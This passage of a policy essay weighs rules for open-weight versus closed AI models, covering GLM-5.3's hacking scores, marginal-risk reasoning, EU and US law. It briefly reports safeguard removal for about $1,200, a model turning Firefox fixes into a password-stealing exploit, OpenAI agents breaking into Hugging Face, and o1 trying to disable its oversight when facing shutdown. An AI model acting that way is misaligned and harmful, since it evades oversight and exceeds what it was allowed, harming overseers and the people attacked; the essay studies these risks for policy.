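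Vonk cites some scores from Anthropic's report. In a test of attacks on the part of the Chrome browser that runs web code, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit (a working method of attack) in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. A difference that small could be chance. In a harder test on open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of tasks, up from zero for its predecessor GLM-5.2, and Mythos Preview succeeded on 6%. Vonk estimates that removing GLM-5.3's "brakes" costs about $1,200.

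Several groups with no commercial interest in Anthropic's products also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable. CAISI judged it the most capable open-weight model at hacking. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. That was Irregular's best result for an open model, but the leading closed models did better. Z.ai's own figures, reported by Baptista and Chen, also show a gap. On one test of turning known flaws into attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

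Openness explains only part of Anthropic's findings. Simple tricks that talk a model out of refusing would presumably also work if Z.ai had kept the weights and sold access, so the figures of 64% to 100% are better evidence of how carefully Z.ai trained the model to refuse than of the effects of openness. Axios reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, which was also a separate decision from publishing the weights. The $1,200 figure is much better evidence against openness, because even excellent refusal training would probably not have held up for long against someone with the weights and that much money.

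### Marginal risk

Knowing what an open model can do for an attacker isn't enough to tell how much harm its release causes, because attackers already have search engines, older models and help from one another. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that analysts should measure marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. To estimate it, an analyst has to name a specific threat, establish how much harm occurs without the model and how well existing defences work, and then look for evidence of what the model adds and how hard the added risk is to defend against. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed studies of several kinds of misuse and found that most had not done enough of this to support a conclusion.

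To see why the comparison matters, suppose 1,000 people a year attempt a certain kind of attack and 5% succeed with existing tools.

| Situation | Attempts | Success rate | Successful attacks | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tools only | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | |
| A new open model helps attackers | 1,000 | 8% | 80 | 30 |
| Defenders also use it and stop a quarter of the attacks | 1,000 | 6% | 60 | 10 |
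| The same, but the model attracts 500 more attackers | 1,500 | 6% | 90 | 40 |

In the second row, a headline about 80 AI-assisted attacks would be accurate but would overstate the effect of the release, which is 30 additional attacks. Defenders can offset much of that increase, and new attackers can more than cancel out the defenders' effect. If another developer would have published an equally capable model four months later, the release adds only four months' worth of those additional attacks, or about ten.

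Comparing each open model only with the previous one misses harm that builds up over several releases. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 attempted attacks succeed, and that five developers then publish models in turn, each raising the success rate by one percentage point. Each developer can honestly call its contribution small, because its model adds only ten successful attacks, but together the five models double the total to 100. A regulator therefore also needs a fixed baseline, such as the harm in a particular year.

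OpenAI made this kind of comparison before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They found that it might add slightly to the biological abilities of existing open models, but not substantially. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes gpt-oss as the only frontier open-weight model, to its authors' knowledge, for which a developer had reported such tests before release. For other models, regulators would have to guess how much a release adds to what existing open models can do, which is central to the calculation.

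### The trial with 153 novices

The best direct evidence on marginal risk in biology comes from a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resembled producing a virus from genetic material. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the others only the internet. The core tasks were completed by 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

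This result is a good reason to doubt claims that chatbots of that period turned novices into virologists. Many earlier studies had tested whether models could answer questions about laboratory work, which is easier than doing it. But the percentages correspond to only about four people who succeeded in one group and five in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. When the researchers combined the results for individual tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62 (a large help).

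The trial's participants also had little experience, so the result does not show how much a model would help a trained biologist, who can recognise and fix a bad answer. The trial did not compare open with closed models either. If the general lag of about four months applies to biology, which nobody has established, open models reached the level of the trial's models around the end of 2025. The result is therefore somewhat reassuring about the open models of that time, but it provides little evidence about models available in December 2026, which are more than a year newer.

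In cybersecurity, the release of GLM-5.3 has produced some evidence outside the laboratory. Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early October that little had visibly changed more than a month after the weights came out. He concluded that even an accidental release of Mythos would have looked like an acceleration of existing trouble, not the disaster some had predicted. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks followed, which people in the field called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by his view but admits that he is nervous about it.

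The quiet September and the bad October are both weak evidence. Defenders often find disclosed flaws before attackers do, and other models could have found the same flaws. A few weeks is also a short time to plan, carry out and discover a serious attack. Nobody monitors private copies of GLM-5.3, so attacks that used the model may never be counted as such.

### What the critics' premises support

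Mozilla's report mentions East African farmers who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on the phone. If the model's weights are public, nobody can recall it, monitor every copy or stop people from modifying it, but this doesn't matter because a model that recognises leaf diseases is no use to a hacker. The same three limits apply to almost every open model, and they become alarming only when the model can do something dangerous. The critics' argument therefore supports taking extra care before releasing a capable model's weights much more strongly than it supports sorting all models by openness first. Even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the same tests for every sufficiently capable model.

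Hedlin raises a practical objection to a ban. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, so a US ban on publishing weights would bind American developers while people everywhere could still download GLM-5.3. The US would also lose influence over the safety of the open models that the rest of the world uses. This is a serious objection to a ban but a weaker one to testing, which the US could require of its own developers without stopping all releases. Hedlin wants more public money for American open models and research into safeguards that users can't easily remove. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* shows that this research is still far from its goal.

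### The defenders' argument

The open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, dated 24 July 2026, makes the best-known recent case for open models. It appeared while Washington was considering a ban on leading Chinese models, which Fortune (2026) describes as the issue behind the dispute. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) says that Microsoft organised the letter and that 235 companies had signed it by early August. Willison interprets it as an attempt to prevent a ban or limits on open models. A later version of the letter lists Google and OpenAI as signatories, but not Anthropic.

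The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but argue that prohibition is the wrong response. They want the government to fund computing for start-ups and researchers, avoid "premature restrictions", and base protections on demonstrated harms. Many signatories have money at stake, as Anthropic does. Nvidia and AMD sell the chips that open models run on, and Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave rent out computing, so they gain when more customers run their own models.

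Their first argument is that if only a few companies control the best models, those companies can set prices, refuse customers and shape what everyone else may build. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing this concentration of power the clearest argument for open models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that rules that penalise open models would favour closed ones in the US.

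The lower price of open models gives this argument some support. AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Mozilla reports a survey in which 79% of developers used open models, though these reached finished products less often than closed ones. Low prices also help attackers. And the argument from power doesn't by itself justify lighter rules for every open model. It supports sparing a university or a small company an expensive set of tests, but gives little reason to spare Meta, which can afford them. An exemption based on the developer's size would serve the purpose better than one based on openness.

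The signatories also argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. The standard example is Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 in July. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (2026) describes another, in which a software team asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for help with a security scan and got refusals. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a Linux Foundation project of companies, security firms and researchers, wants to give such teams models and tools that they can run and inspect themselves. The alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* argues that security depends not only on the model but also on the software that lets it act, the checks on what it may do, and the means to stop it and recover.

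That emphasis makes the alliance's case easier to accept, but also narrower than it first looks. Most of the items on its list could be open even if the most capable models stayed closed. The alliance also proposes an exchange that would confidentially collect reports of AI incidents and near misses, warn those affected, and turn repeated failures into shared protections. Closed developers could take part as well as open ones could.

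Finally, the signatories expect openness to make models safer because more people can examine them. They compare AI with open-source software, where many volunteers look for flaws in public code. The comparison is partly right, since outsiders can test and retrain an open model without permission. But the maintainers of a public program can fix a flaw and send everyone an update. If a volunteer finds that an open model gives dangerous help, they can warn people and improve the next model, but anyone who wants that help can keep using the old one. Publicizing some flaws also helps attackers find them.

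### Whether attackers gain more

Critics reply that attackers may gain more from open models than defenders do. A defender has to fix every serious flaw and get the fix to every user, while an attacker needs only one flaw that someone has not yet fixed.

Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this on Firefox, a browser with about 200 million users. Firefox's code is public, and its maker, Mozilla, publishes security fixes before the update that contains them reaches users. A careful reader can tell from a fix where the flaw was. The researchers had GLM-5.3 work backwards from each fix to the flaw, then to an exploit. For about $1,000 of computing, it produced a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer and steal saved passwords without the visitor clicking on anything. The method worked against six recent Firefox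 releases.

The experiment is good evidence that a cheap open model can produce exploits faster than software is normally updated. Lambert points out that an attacker would still have to get people to visit the page, which is one of several steps between an exploit and real harm. A company that screens requests might also have trouble stopping this use, since security teams routinely study published fixes. But a closed developer could notice a customer doing this repeatedly and ask questions. Software makers can respond to both kinds of model by sending out updates faster.

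Nobody has measured whether open release helps defenders more than attackers across cybersecurity as a whole. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI calls that overstated, according to The Next Web. Each may be right about some defenders. A large company with its own security staff can put a new model to work within days. A small hospital that updates its software twice a year benefits little from the same release, while its attackers can use the model immediately.

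Much therefore depends on who gets a model first. Because open developers are behind, some defenders now get a few months' head start, but this mainly helps defenders that closed developers choose to give access to. A developer could instead plan a head start by sharing an open model with defenders before publishing the weights. Z.ai did something close to this with GLM-5.3 when it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. If they had only the two-week delay, that was probably enough time to find some flaws but not to get fixes onto most people's machines.

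## The argument for dividing by transparency, review and security

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, nobody outside OpenAI held the weights of the main model, and Hugging Face had no idea who was attacking it. A rule about published weights would have helped neither company. People who would rather sort developers by their conduct reason roughly like this:

1. Open and closed systems can both cause serious harm.
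2. Outsiders can prevent that harm only if they know about the danger, can test for it, and can rely on the developer to keep the system secure.
3. A government can ask every developer for disclosure, review and security, whether or not the developer publishes its weights.
4. Lawmakers should therefore build policy around these three things and give openness a smaller role.

### Who holds this view

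Many people hold parts of this view, but few defend all of it. Bommasani and colleagues come close in the California report. They combine disclosure, outside testing, whistleblower protection and accident reporting in one package, and want companies to disclose how they protect unreleased weights. They also warn that "openness and transparency are not the same". But to decide which developers a rule covers, they discuss thresholds such as training compute and number of users, rather than using the package to sort developers.

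Joseph Gonzalez, a senior adviser to that report, published a more political version of the argument with Asawa a year later. They call the choice between unsafe open models and concentrated power a false one. They argue that if only a few companies have frontier models, policymakers depend on those companies for expertise, because almost everyone who understands the technology works there. Open weights alone don't solve the problem, because frontier models cost too much for most open developers and nobody knows how to enforce safeguards on weights after a broad release. Weaker open models would be safer but would leave power with the same few companies.

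Asawa and Gonzalez want new nonprofit institutions that "sit between secrecy and unrestricted release". These would have enough money and computing to do their own frontier research, and could study companies' models through secure white-box access. Companies now decide who gets access, when, and what researchers may study. Asawa and Gonzalez compare this with medicine, where a company develops a drug but does not have the only say in approving it. They call their proposal a sketch. It leaves a large gap, because the institutions would get part of their money from industry and no company would be obliged to let them in.

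Others support the same duties for open and closed developers without proposing new institutions. Writing for the Brennan Center for Justice, Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors". In Anthropic's July statement on open weights, Dario Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, commenting on that statement, prefers rules based on capability, risk and enforceable controls to rules based on openness alone. Amodei and the law firm would both use capability to decide who has duties, and those duties would be testing or other controls.

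### Both kinds of system can do harm

Even the companies that campaign for open weights accept that closed models can be dangerous. The open letter on Microsoft's site warns that they can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Bommasani and colleagues raised the issue a year before the break-in. They cited a test in which OpenAI's o1 model, given information suggesting that it would be shut down if it pursued its goal, tried to disable its oversight 5% of the time. They doubted that such results showed an immediate danger, but pointed out that biosecurity rules cover research inside a laboratory even if the laboratory never releases anything.

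In a more extreme example, Amodei writes that the most dangerous model may be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and security services. A rule about open weights would miss this model, but so would a disclosure rule, because its developer would not file a report. To prevent this, he proposes keeping powerful chips out of China.

However, the risk of some harms differs between open and closed models. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, expects attackers to avoid relying heavily on closed models because the companies have teams that detect and block misuse. Openness therefore matters a great deal for misuse by outsiders and much less for accidents inside a company. Both kinds of system can do serious harm. That is a good reason to reject a law that ignores closed models, but it does not show that openness should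 be a minor consideration.

### Knowing about a danger and stopping it

If reviewers discover after release that an open-weight model can break into the control systems of waterworks, they can warn the waterworks, but anyone who already has a copy can keep using it.

Disclosure and review are therefore most useful before release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends giving auditors full access at that stage and then releasing the model to progressively larger groups. For an open-weight model, the early groups would need to use a hosted service, because anyone who received the weights could pass them on.

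The word "only" in the second premise is also too strong. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* argues that the hard limits on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons lie largely outside AI models, such as the need for practical skill and laboratory access, controls on materials, and screening of synthetic DNA orders. These protections work even if an AI developer discloses nothing, though the people running them could do better if they knew what the newest models can do.

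Disclosure by closed developers can also help people prepare for open models. Scott Alexander's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on Astral Codex Ten, treats the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare for danger. But the public can use that time only if the company that first finds a dangerous ability in its closed model discloses it. This is one of the best arguments for disclosure, and it means a closed developer's test results can help people who will never use its products.

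Transparency, review and security can supply evidence, but somebody must also have the authority to act on it, including by stopping a release. In an interview with the Carnegie Council, Elizabeth Seger, then at the British think tank Demos, said a law can require a company to run safety tests, but "you find X, and then what?" The law still has to say which results would delay a release or restrict it to a hosted service. Nobody has yet settled the standards for that decision, as Cotra points out for the risk of losing control of AI.

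### Security duties end when the weights are public

Every developer can publish test results and admit reviewers, but an open developer can't keep its weights secret because it aims to publish them. If "secure" means that nobody can copy the weights without permission, every released open-weight model fails, however careful its developer was, and the supposedly neutral criterion ends up dividing models by openness.

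Existing rules avoid this by ending the security duty at release. SB 53, California's frontier AI law, requires large developers to describe their cybersecurity for "unreleased model weights", according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced on the site *AI Act Documents*, asks signatories to protect a model until its weights are public or securely deleted. It also exempts any model that is less capable than one people can already download.

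That exemption makes sense, since a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one that is freely available. But a strong open release can then end the duty to guard weaker closed models, even if their developers have changed nothing. A regulator applying these security rules has to know which weights are public, so the rules still depend on openness, even though it may not be the main dividing line.

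An open developer still has to secure a model's weights before releasing them. If someone stole the weights during testing, the tests would be pointless, because the developer could no longer respond to a bad result by withholding the model. The developer also has to contain the agents it is testing. A closed developer has the same two duties, and both could apply to every powerful model during development.

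After a model is released, a government could place some duties on companies other than its developer. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that sites offering models for download, and companies that run models for customers, could regularly publish figures on how the models are used, which the developer of an open model often cannot collect. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) goes further and proposes controlling the chips that run the weights. An authority could slow chips down remotely, revoke their licences, or stop them from working in certain places. To limit abuse, several countries would have to approve such steps jointly, independent auditors would check the records, and the rules would expire unless renewed.

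Chip controls could restrict a model that needs 64 accelerators, but they would do little about a small model running on a graphics card that someone already owns. They would also give whoever operates them power over a great deal of harmless computing.

### The people who modify copies

A developer can take responsibility for the model it tested, but not for every version that strangers make from it. According to the AI Frontiers article, by August 2025 people had shared more than 38,000 modified versions of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen, which is over 338,000 in total, not counting private ones. No regulator could review them all, and most are probably harmless.

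Kapoor and colleagues warned in 2024 that open developers would find it "intrinsically challenging, if not impossible" to comply with rules that make developers responsible for downstream use. They gave the example of a law requiring watermarks, hidden marks that identify AI output. A developer can build watermarking into a model it publishes but cannot stop people from removing it.

A law could make anyone who substantially modifies a powerful model and offers it to the public test and document the new version. This would cover companies and well-known hobbyists but not criminals who remove the safeguards in private, and those criminals are the main reason people worry about modification. The best available substitute is to make the original developer run a tampering test before release. A closed developer that keeps customers from changing its model would need the same test only to prepare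 for theft, so a rule based on conduct again has to take openness into account.

### When disclosure helps attackers

Transparency can also conflict with security. The forum post *Thoughts on open source AI* illustrates this with an example from cryptography. If someone publishes a flaw in a widely used encryption scheme, criminals can use it immediately. But if honest researchers always keep such flaws secret, nobody fixes them, and eventually a criminal finds one anyway.

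One solution is to share different information with different people. Bommasani and colleagues would make general information about risks public, especially if other models have already shown the same risks. Details of a specific flaw would go first to the people who can fix it. Companies could give sensitive commercial information to the government alone, if the government can keep it safe. SB 53 also lets companies redact parts of their published safety plans to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

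This works less well for open models, because nobody can fix all the copies. Likely targets, such as software makers, may then need early warning the most.

Secrecy towards the public also has a drawback, since people have to trust the authority that receives the information. Asawa and Gonzalez use the example of nuclear weapons to suggest a limit on such secrecy. Governments kept weapon designs secret, but independent scientists understood the underlying physics well enough to warn the public and challenge official policy. Asawa and Gonzalez stress that AI is not a nuclear weapon, but they consider it worse in one respect, because fewer and fewer people outside private companies know how the most capable systems work. On this view, a company may withhold the details of an attack, but it may not withhold everything outsiders need to judge the safety of its systems.

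Much useful disclosure does not conflict with security. A hacker gains nothing from learning who tested a model, how long they had, or who paid them. Bommasani and colleagues argue that the industry's practices are still so immature that companies could become more transparent without giving up security. That seems right for most basic facts about reviews, but wrong for a working exploit or a detailed description of a company's defences.

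### Whether neutral rules favour closed developers

*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues in detail that rules written for everyone can still hurt open developers most. Its author, Ben Brooks, is a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and used to lead public policy at Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI published its gpt-oss models two days before releasing the stronger, closed GPT-5, and Meta suggested that it might keep its most advanced future models behind paywalls. Brooks concludes from these events that companies were settling on keeping their frontier models closed and releasing only less advanced ones openly, and that regulation could make this arrangement permanent.

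Brooks expects that to happen because regulators and courts base their idea of reasonable care mainly on what closed developers do. Open developers, unlike closed ones, have "no custody" of their models after release. If the law requires export licences or makes developers liable for misuse, the same rules apply to both, but only closed developers can readily comply. In his view, exempting cheap or small models does not solve this, because the exemptions stop applying near the frontier. An open developer that grows past the limit suddenly faces liability it cannot estimate.

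Brooks then argues that governments should restrict powerful open models only when they pose an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. Evidence for a restriction should meet a minimum level of confidence, so a frightening but speculative estimate would not be enough. Others can also reduce the risk, including banks that block payments, companies that fix software, and sellers of dangerous materials. He fears that restricting open models too early could lead to "digital feudalism", in which workers and small businesses depend on a few companies for an essential tool.

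The objection is strongest against duties that require control after release. Many proposed duties do not:

| Duty | Closed developer | Open developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish test results before release | Can comply | Can comply |
| Admit reviewers before release | Can comply | Can comply |
| Guard weights and contain agents before release | Can comply | Can comply |
| Guard weights after release | Can comply, with good security | Cannot comply |
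| Monitor users and cut off misusers | Can comply, imperfectly | Only on services it runs |
| Prevent harm from modified copies | Can control versions on its own machines | Mostly cannot comply |

Brooks accepts most of what the first two rows require. If necessary, he writes, governments could make frontier developers get outside evaluations before release, share the findings with bodies such as CAISI or AISI, and explain their decision in writing. He sees few good public-interest objections to this. His argument is therefore compatible with much of the transparency and review package, and mainly concerns liability, licensing and control of users.

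On cost, Seger replies that strict tests would apply only to the most advanced models, whose developers can afford them, while smaller competitors would avoid the expense. She sees this as a limit on the largest companies, "capping their power a bit". But the exemption for smaller competitors may have to shrink. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) says that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require more legislation. If the exemption shrank, Brooks's worry about what happens at the limit would apply to many more developers.

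Alexander replies differently. He is neutral on open weights and opposes spending political effort on a ban, but he would still support a good safety policy that incidentally harmed open models, as long as its supporters admitted the harm. This seems fair. A rule requiring an emergency brake in every lift is harder on a manufacturer whose design cannot include one, but that does not make it biased. It would be biased if brake makers had lobbied against a cheaper measure that protected passengers equally well.

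Lobbying is a reasonable concern. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July letter organised by employees of frontier AI companies, with more than 1,300 signatures, asks the US government to support an international effort to slow development. Scott (2026), examining the letter in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, warns that such an effort could make these companies indispensable for defining the dangers and writing the rules. Amodei says that protecting American companies from competition has never been his goal, and he supports exempting less capable models developed by start-ups and universities. Even if he is sincere, regulators should get their technical advice from people who do not work for the companies they regulate.

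Stanford CRFM raised another objection in the first edition of the transparency index, in 2023. It found open developers considerably more transparent than closed ones, and warned that heavy liability or monitoring duties could reduce transparency by driving open developers away. The 2025 scores weaken this argument, because three of the five open developers scored below the closed average. If a law required disclosure, transparency would also depend less on what open developers disclose voluntarily.

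Brooks's claim about evidence is also dated. He wrote in August 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. A year later, GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks by itself. That makes a serious hacking risk much less speculative, though it does not prove that a ban would help.

The remaining dispute is over what to do when tests are inconclusive. Brooks would allow the release. *Beyond the Binary* would allow it only with credible evidence that developers can effectively reduce the risks. The forum post *Some thoughts on open-source AI* would ideally keep open models a year or two behind the frontier, so that people could prepare. If a model could plausibly have catastrophic abilities, wrongly delaying its release is usually safer than wrongly allowing it, but a standard of proof that no developer can meet would amount to a permanent ban. All three positions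 need good tests before release, at least to identify which models the dispute applies to.

### One line or three

A developer can do well on one criterion and badly on another. A military laboratory might guard its weights very well but tell the public nothing and refuse all outside reviewers. The developers of Olmo publish their data and code and let anyone examine the model, but they cannot keep its released weights secret. OpenAI's security failed in the July break-in, but the company then published a long account of it and gave METR access.

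If each of the three criteria is pass or fail, there are eight possible combinations, and a regulator who wants a single line has to decide how to treat the six with mixed results. If security includes keeping weights secret, requiring a pass on all three would exclude every released open-weight model. Adding up points would let a company offset weak containment with excellent paperwork, which would do little to prevent another break-in.

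Regulators should require transparency, review and security wherever they apply, with a separate standard for each, because the three support each other. A regulator often learns about a company's security only because the company discloses it, and a reviewer can check whether the disclosure is true. Good security also makes it safer to give reviewers deep access. A company that fails to contain its agents should have to fix its containment before resuming risky tests, whatever it has published. An open developer that has tested its model thoroughly should not fail merely because people can download the model, but the regulator can object to the release if the tests find a serious danger.

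## Laws and policies that divide by openness

Governments that distinguish between open and closed models have mostly regulated open ones less strictly. The European Union exempts developers of open models from some paperwork, a short-lived American export rule restricted only closed weights, and the White House left open models out of the voluntary review it set up in August 2026. Bills in the US Congress would instead treat open models more strictly, making it a crime to publish some models without a licence.

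### The European Union's exemption

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and Article 53 sets lighter duties for open ones. To count as open, a model needs a free and open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. The developer must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. This test is stricter than requiring only downloadable weights, but looser than the Open Source Initiative's definition, because the developer can keep the training code and data private.

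Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a model does not qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption if its licence allows only research use or limits the number of users. Meta's Llama licence has such a limit, so Llama would not qualify. A developer that charges for the model also loses the exemption.

If a model poses no systemic risk, its developer has five main duties when the model is closed and only two when it is open:

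| Duty | Closed, no systemic risk | Open, no systemic risk | Systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
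| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test for and reduce serious risks, report incidents, secure the model | No | No | Yes |

The Act's preamble justifies the exemption by treating a model as highly transparent once its weights, architecture and instructions for use are public. The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives this view little support, since DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba published weights but disclosed little else. Lawmakers had a better reason for keeping the two remaining duties. These duties deal with what was in the training data and whether the developer respected copyright, which weights do not reveal.

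The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, mainly those above the Act's threshold of 10^25 training operations. According to the preamble, transparency and an open licence are not enough to exempt the developer of such a model. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The preamble calls this notice especially valuable for models that developers plan to publish, because complying with the Act may be harder after release.

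The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, mainly concerned deadlines for high-risk uses of AI and included no change to the exemption for open models.

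*Beyond the Binary* warns that the EU could end up with a two-tier system, with rigorous scrutiny for closed models and minimal oversight for equally capable open ones. The text of the Act mostly avoids this, because the exemption for open models doesn't lift any safety tests. The Act requires those tests for every model above the threshold, open or closed, and for none below it.

The larger gap concerns people who modify a model. Under the Commission's guidelines, they generally take on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Vonk estimates that removing the safeguards from GLM-5.3 costs about $1,200, far less than a third of the cost of training it.

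### American policy from 2023 to 2025

In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, to study powerful models with widely available weights. In *Launch of NTIAs Public Consultation Process* (2024), a transcript from the digital rights group CDT, one speaker welcomed the speed of the consultation but thought the government was right to act carefully on open models because hard issues remained.

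In a July 2024 report, the NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions on open weights or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to collect evidence of risks, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if the risks became serious enough, possibly by restricting access to some weights. The agency also wanted to judge open weights by their marginal risk compared with alternatives, including closed models.

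The NTIA's report created no duties, and the agency had no power to enforce any. The report also covered only what the executive order called dual-use foundation models, which had at least tens of billions of parameters, so a small model with dangerous abilities could escape attention. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The report's advice to wait and monitor was reasonable for the open models of 2024, but it depended on continued monitoring.

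A week before the revocation, the Biden administration had announced an export rule that did create duties. It covered advanced chips and, for the first time, the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies needed a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, another part of the Commerce Department, to send such weights to most countries, though many companies based in the US and allied countries could use an exception. The rule did not apply to published weights, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out.

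Under the rule, a company might have needed a licence to send a model's weights to one customer in India, but it could have posted the same weights online for everybody without one. The bureau reasoned that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks at the time. The rule also released closed models from control once a more powerful open model existed, so that companies would not have to guard a model weaker than one anyone could download for free.

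Exempting published weights also fits the rest of US export law, which generally does not cover freely published software (Stout 2026, *Open Models, Closed Minds*). Adding a foreign company to the government's restricted list limits what Americans may send it, but does not stop them from downloading its models. A ban on a free model file under emergency economic powers would also run into an exemption for informational materials, which courts relied on when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Restrictions on downloading open models would therefore probably face lawsuits, though Congress could write a new law.

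The rule had another gap, because an export licence for weights does not prevent distillation, in which a developer copies some of a closed model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Stout cites Anthropic's finding that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

On 13 May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the export rule, two days before companies would have had to comply with most of it. It objected to the paperwork and to the treatment of friendly countries as second-tier partners, not to the exemption for open weights.

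The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 praised open models because start-ups can use them without depending on a closed provider, businesses can run them on sensitive data, and researchers can study them. The plan left the decision to publish weights to developers, but asked agencies to help start-ups and academics get computing power and to encourage small businesses to adopt open models. It did not define "open" in precise legal terms, because nobody's duties depended on the word. It also recommended government testing of frontier models for national security risks and did not exempt open ones, though an exemption followed a year later.

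### The White House framework of August 2026

The framework grew out of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not distinguish between open and closed models. It requires officials to create a classified test of hacking ability and a threshold for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models meet the threshold. Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order states that none of this authorises a mandatory licence to develop or publish a model.

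The division between open and closed models appeared when officials briefed companies on the finished framework on 4 August. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that a covered model had to be closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. The framework did not clearly define the last two conditions. It also stated that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release.

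Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that the review covers closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. Ramkumar's sources expected OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to take part, while Meta and SpaceX might not have to. Review is voluntary, but industry executives thought skipping it would be risky, particularly if a safety problem came to light later. Open developers do not face this pressure, but some may want a review and are unsure how to get one. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, found that companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model.

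The White House has published neither the framework nor its reason for leaving open models out, and it did not respond when Gold asked for comment. People outside the administration have suggested several:

- Open models are less capable. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, mention that open models did not yet match the best American closed ones. But a capability threshold would leave out weaker models anyway, without any mention of openness.
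- Voluntary review cannot reach Chinese developers. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3. This is true, but does not explain why the framework also leaves out open models from Nvidia, an American company.
- The administration wants American open models to succeed. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that this is the stated aim of Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Kyle Chan of Brookings put it more sharply in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), where he judged the administration more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of Chinese competition.

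The third explanation seems the most likely, since it matches the Action Plan, but it supports making testing cheap for open developers more than it supports forgoing testing. It is also unclear whether the exemption helps them. Nolan reports that some people expected companies trying to catch up with the leaders to face fewer obstacles, while others feared that customers would prefer closed models because they were "government-approved".

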